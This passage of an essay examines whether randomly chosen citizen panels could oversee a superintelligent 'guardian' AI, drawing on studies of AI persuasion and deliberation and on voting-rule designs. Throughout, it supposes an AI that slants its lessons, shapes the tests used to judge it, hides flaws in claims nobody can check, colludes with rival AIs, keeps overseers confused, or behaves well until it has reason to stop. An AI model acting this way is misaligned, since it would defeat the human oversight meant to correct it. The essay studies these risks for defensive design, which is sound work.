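An honest teacher can explain her methods to her pupils without spoiling their effect, which a manipulator usually cannot do. If the guardian's pupils would feel cheated on learning why it had chosen certain examples, that is a reason to suspect persuasion. But the guardian might leave something out of a reassuring explanation, and its pupils would have trouble finding out what.

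Examiners could instead test whether lessons make pupils better at telling good plans from bad ones. They would show 50 sound plans and 50 with a hidden flaw to two classes, one taught by people and one by the guardian. Suppose both classes start by approving 30 of the sound plans and 20 of the flawed ones. A class that later approves 40 sound plans and 10 flawed ones has become better at telling them apart, while a class that approves 40 sound plans and 30 flawed ones has only become more inclined to approve plans. Both classes would get the same score on a test that used only sound plans.

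Such a test could catch a careless teacher, but it works only for flaws that the examiners understand, and the flaws in a superintelligence's plans might be far subtler. Rost warns that a superintelligence could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. The guardian could teach its pupils to spot the kinds of flaw that examiners were likely to use and leave them unable to spot others.

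### Keeping some opinion independent

A government could keep part of the pool away from the guardian. For example, it could have human teachers run some schools without the guardian and draw some or all of the overseers from those schools' former pupils. If a lottery chose the schools, any later difference in opinion between their pupils and other pupils would be evidence of the guardian's influence. But the isolated pupils would still talk to friends and read books that the guardian had helped to write. They might also learn less, so a panel drawn from them could reject the guardian's plans out of ignorance. Many parents would object to giving their children a worse education for an experiment, and those who volunteered would be unusual.

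Drawing only people who grew up before the guardian would avoid that objection. In the example above, they still make up two-thirds of the pool after twenty years. However, they too would talk to the guardian as adults, and eventually none of them would be left.

Alternatively, AIs from separate developers could teach different parts of the population. Suppose three AIs each teach a third of it, and one slants its lessons enough to raise its pupils' support for a plan from 40% to 55%. Support in the whole population rises to only 45%, and the chance that a panel of 101 has a majority for the plan is about 16%, compared with 84% if that AI had taught everyone. The other two AIs could also point out the slant. Rost suggests that any workable scheme would probably need several superintelligences that check one another.

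The difficulty is making sure the AIs are independent. If each independently had a 10% chance of slanting its lessons in the same dangerous direction, all three would do so only once in a thousand times. But developers often train AIs on much the same text with similar methods. A 5% chance of a flaw common to all three would raise the overall risk to just over 5%, and adding more AIs of the same kind would not bring it below 5%. All of them might also prefer less demanding overseers and keep quiet about one another's influence.

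The easiest precaution is to record people's views before the superintelligence has had time to influence them. Researchers could ask a large random sample how much risk they would accept from an AI, which decisions humans should keep and what would make them shut it down. Keeping the answers on paper in several countries would make them harder for the AI to alter. A later panel could compare the answers with current opinion, and a large change could trigger an inquiry or a higher voting threshold.

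Such a record would show that opinion had changed, but not whether the guardian had misled people or they had learned something. Earlier generations have been badly wrong on many questions, so their opinions should not bind later generations. The record would also contain no opinions on plans that nobody had imagined when it was made. But researchers can collect this evidence now, while there is no guardian, and will not be able to once the guardian has been teaching people for a generation.

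## Whether randomly chosen overseers could judge a superintelligence

Suppose a fair lottery has picked 101 people from a pool that nobody has influenced, and a guardian superintelligence asks them to approve a plan. They know less than the guardian about every part of the plan, and most of what they learn will come from the guardian or from people who rely on it. The lottery makes it unlikely that the guardian has packed the panel with allies, but it doesn't help the members judge whether the guardian is right.

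### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence on how well AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute ran four experiments and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

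The AIs moved opinion 13 or 14 points further than the control conversation did. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

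The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by 21p.

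The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were very bad at telling when a partner was making things up.

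When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From a conversation to a panel

Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Suppose a panel of 100 starts with 40 members in favour of a plan and 60 against. If the AI converts 48% of the opponents and no supporters change sides, the plan gets 69 votes, enough for a two-thirds majority. With human persuaders, it would get between 54 and 60.

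A real panel could easily behave differently from the participants in these experiments, who talked to one stranger about a subject that might not have mattered much to them, with no opponent to answer the AI's claims. Panel members who deliberate for days can compare notes, question the other side and ask a specialist to check a figure. But discussion could also make things worse, because members the AI has convinced would repeat its arguments to the rest. None of the four experiments tested a group, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

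They do suggest two precautions. An organiser could limit the length of the guardian's submissions and give its opponents several days to answer each one, though a superintelligence might need only a few well-chosen words to persuade the panel. The organiser could also make the panel wait before voting, since persuasion would be strongest straight after the last hearing. But the effect faded over months in which participants presumably heard little more from the AI about the proposal, so it would not fade in the same way for a panel that kept consulting the guardian.

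### AI as a briefer or mediator

AI models can change people's opinions even when they aren't instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six models that had no such instructions. After about ten minutes, 44% said their views had changed. On average, opinions moved in directions similar to those in deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals, where people had heard balanced briefings and competing experts. This is mildly reassuring about today's models.

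But unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues also found no reliable difference in how the six models changed opinions, although each came from a different developer. An organiser who gave each member a different AI adviser might therefore get less variety than expected.

An AI that only asks questions may be safer. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, divided 1,173 people into 391 groups of three to discuss American policies by text. Some participants first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. Groups that had used the chatbot had moderately better discussions, with fuller reasons and more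 respect for counterarguments. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, though Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model and some human ratings.

People who used the chatbot changed their opinions mostly during their private conversation with it, while people in the other groups changed theirs during the discussion. On a panel, members would then do much of their thinking where no other member could challenge it. This might do no harm if the chatbot were neutral, but a biased chatbot would be harder to notice than a biased speaker in the room.

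AI can also steer a group during its discussions. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues' *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions, most with an AI facilitator, about how to divide real money among charities. The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but some shifted a charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measured participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator had influenced the result. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a similar gap between participants' impressions and measured results across recent studies of AI facilitators.

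Parisi and colleagues detected these shifts by comparing many groups. A single panel would allow no such comparison, and its members' satisfaction would be poor evidence that nobody had steered them. Parallel panels with different facilitators, or with none, could reveal some of the influence.

A mediator may have still more power if it writes the group's conclusions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that looks for common ground. Each member writes an opinion, and one AI model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

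Participants endorsed these statements more strongly than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. After the round of criticism, the system gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer can choose how to count the predicted votes, and therefore how much to protect minorities. But counting the votes accurately would not help if the first model had drafted 32 statements that all suited the guardian. The simulated election would then choose the most popular of them, just as a fair lottery would pick a name from a rigged shortlist.

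### When every check depends on understanding

Rost argues that a superintelligence would weaken oversight even if it meant well. His April 2026 paper tests institutions against six requirements from political theory and AI safety, three of which depend directly on understanding. An authority is legitimate only if citizens can weigh its reasons, and accountable only if they can judge its performance. Citizens are safe from domination only if they can contest its decisions. People who could not understand a superintelligence at all would lose all three protections.

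More openness might not enable overseers to judge a superintelligence. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that Wisconsin courts used to estimate whether offenders would commit more crimes, is an example of the first kind. Its developer kept the method secret, and publishing it would have solved that problem. A diligent reader can work through even a 200-page judicial opinion, but a superintelligence might reason in steps that no human could follow.

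Overseers could judge such an AI by its results instead, as a patient might trust a surgeon without understanding the operation. Rost considers this the most promising route, but it depends on knowing what would have happened without the AI, which is difficult when the AI has changed so much. A deceptive AI could also produce good results until it had a reason to stop. Even without deception, a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If each plan has a 1% chance of catastrophe, an AI has a 37% chance of completing 100 plans without one.

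One objection is that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he defines the AI as beyond human understanding and then tests it against standards that require understanding. He replies that the same standards produce mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything fails them. This answers only part of the objection, because the result for a superintelligence still follows largely from its definition. His analysis is more useful as a guide to which tasks require understanding. Overseers can refuse a plan they don't understand, and they can check some results without knowing how anyone found them.

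Courts already have trouble overseeing human experts. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need specialised agencies to solve technical problems, but the agencies' expertise makes their decisions hard for judges and legislators to assess. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court, who admitted during a case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A confused panel might likewise defer to the guardian.

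Caputo hopes that AI can help overseers by translating technical records and pointing out the assumptions a decision depends on. This could work well for overseeing a government agency. To oversee a superintelligence, the panel would need a translator that is independent of the guardian but can understand it. An AI simple enough for people to trust might understand the guardian no better than they do.

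### Would experts do better?

In the experiments, knowing more about an issue gave people only limited protection against AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. This gives some support to the idea that the difference between a professor and a bus driver would be too small to matter when overseeing a guardian far more capable than any human. But the participants were members of the public, and a virologist is much better placed to judge a false claim about viruses than someone who follows the news.

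Which claims an overseer can check matters more than how far her ability falls below the guardian's. Suppose a plan depends on ten claims. Any careful adult could check four of them, specialists could check eight, and no human could check the other two. If the guardian has made an honest mistake in one of the ten, with each equally likely, a lay panel could find it 40% of the time and specialists 80% of the time. Drawing overseers at random instead of choosing specialists would then halve the chance of finding the mistake.

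If the guardian is hiding a flaw, it will hide it in one of the two claims that nobody can check, and the specialists will do no better than the lay panel. Either group could protect itself by rejecting any plan that depends on a claim it cannot check. The specialists could then safely approve more plans than the lay panel, because they can check more claims. But people would lose the guardian's most original ideas, which might be the main reason for having a superintelligence.

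Specialists also know what this kind of plan usually contains, so they can notice a missing safety test that no one has mentioned. Lay members would need someone else to point it out. Because specialists can share blind spots and career interests, they should advise and challenge the panel rather than hold all its votes.

### Assemblies on AI so far

Panels of ordinary people have already discussed AI, though none has overseen a powerful system. In a deliberative poll for Meta's 2023 Community Forum, 393 Americans considered how chatbots should behave, including how human-like they should be and which sources they should use. Hewitt and colleagues later included the poll's proposals in their experiment.

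In November 2025 the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva convened 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The participants produced 20 proposals, and the organisers also surveyed 734 residents, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The centre's summary, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, says the proposals focus on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, and describes the report as a guide for policymakers.

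The European Commission included AI among several topics for a citizens' panel on democratic resilience. As The Brussels Times reported in *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states met three times over three months and made 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would inform its work, which does not oblige it to adopt them.

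More assemblies may follow. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one in the UK.

Other proposals are international. Fortune published a call for a global assembly on AI in 2023, and Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out a version in which a core assembly drawn by lot would work alongside assemblies organised by communities. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's appointed board. Such an assembly would give randomly chosen people some authority over a developer, but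 they would still need someone to explain the company's work to them.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a representative council of 100 Americans, drawn at random for two-year terms. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values AI models should follow, and developers who wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. AI companies, research groups and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit drafts, which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would analyse.

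Choosing a text is easier than writing one. But the council would first have three months of training, with materials compiled by experts from government and industry. Bagg's warning about trainers applies here, since the companies could help teach the people who choose among the companies' own texts. A persuasive AI could also gather 100,000 signatures for a text of its choice. Frazier presents the scheme as a sketch, and a council could reduce these risks by hiring its own critics of the industry.

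### Values for citizens, diagnosis for specialists

The essay *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* also supports dividing the work between lay panels and specialists. Assemblies would decide on values and acceptable risk, and could review afterwards whether institutions had acted properly. They would not investigate why an AI system had failed, because this needs speed and specialised knowledge, and the details could be dangerous to share. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had set beforehand.

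This division is sensible, but whoever estimates the risk can still decide the outcome. Suppose an assembly forbids any plan with more than a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident. If the true risk is one in 200 and the guardian persuades the specialists that it is one in 2,000, the plan passes. The assembly's limit also depends on how much it thinks people will gain by accepting the risk, and the guardian may have supplied that estimate too.

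An assembly could decide in advance what to do when estimates differ. It might require five independent estimates and use the second highest. Someone who wanted to get a dangerous plan approved would then have to push at least four of the five below the limit. One unusually pessimistic specialist could not block a good plan alone, though two could. The rule gives much less protection if all five specialists work from the guardian's data.

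### A yes-or-no jury for an AI

Bagg's oversight juries, which would answer one question after hearing from both sides, could be adapted to this task. "Is this plan good for humanity?" would be a bad question, because jurors would have to understand everything the plan might do. They would have a better chance with "Has an independent team repeated the tests on which this plan depends?" or "Did the guardian act without the approval it needed?" Jurors could answer these by hearing witnesses and comparing records, provided the guardian did not control the records.

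A jury that considers only narrow questions will miss some problems. For example, a guardian allowed to advise the public could change most people's minds without breaking a rule, and a jury that asked only about broken rules would clear it. Someone therefore needs the power to raise new questions, and the guardian should have no say in their wording.

The jury would also need someone to argue against the guardian. Human specialists would have no hidden loyalty to another AI, but they might miss the most important flaw. An AI from another developer would be more likely to find it, though it could share the guardian's faults or interests. If the guardian argued both sides, it could leave the same fact out of both speeches. Using human specialists and a rival AI as separate opponents would be safer than relying on either alone. The organiser could pay them for every flaw testers later confirmed,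 so they had a reason to keep looking even when they expected to lose the vote.

Equal length limits would stop the guardian from overwhelming its opponents with claims. It would also help to require a source for every factual claim and to strike out any claim the other side had no time to check. These rules reduce the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but they could not make the two sides equal if the guardian were better at judging what would persuade each juror.

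### Whether silence means consent

The outcome may depend on what happens if the panel cannot agree. Suppose a panel of 101 needs a two-thirds majority, or 68 votes, to act. If the guardian needs the panel's approval to proceed, it must win 68 votes. But if it may proceed unless the panel votes to stop it, it needs only 34 members who will not vote against it.

| Share of a large pool that supports the guardian | Chance of the 68 votes needed to approve | Chance of the 34 votes needed to prevent a stop |
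|---|---|---|
| 30% | practically zero | about 24% |
| 40% | practically zero | about 92% |
| 55% | less than 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 70% | about 76% | practically certain |

A two-thirds requirement therefore protects people from the guardian under the first rule but protects the guardian under the second, a difference that a designer who considered only the size of the majority would miss.

The rule also determines what happens when members are confused. Suppose 30 members support a plan, 25 oppose it and 46 abstain because they cannot follow the argument. The plan fails if it needs 68 approvals, but goes ahead if stopping it needs 68 votes. A guardian that benefits from abstentions therefore needs only to keep those 46 people unsure, rather than persuade them.

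Treating silence as refusal would let any 34 members block a vaccine during an epidemic, and an outsider who wanted to stop the guardian from acting would need to control only those 34. Where delay is dangerous, the panel could approve certain emergency measures in advance for a fixed period. Renewing any permission must follow the same rule as approving it, because if permission continued until 68 members objected, silence would again count as consent.

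A lower threshold for a pause would give a worried minority some power without letting it decide the matter. The European Union has a weak version of this. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks that the subject of a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission must review the proposal. Rost describes how twelve parliaments did so in 2012, against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission could lawfully have kept the proposal but withdrew it, saying that governments did not support it.

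For a guardian, the pause would have to be binding. Thirty-four members might halt a plan for a week while specialists investigated, after which the guardian would need 68 votes to resume. The panel would have to limit how often the same minority could halt a plan. Some plans, such as changing a medicine that patients already depend on, cannot be stopped safely halfway. Before approving a plan, the panel should therefore ask what would happen if people stopped it after a week, and have engineers test the answer.
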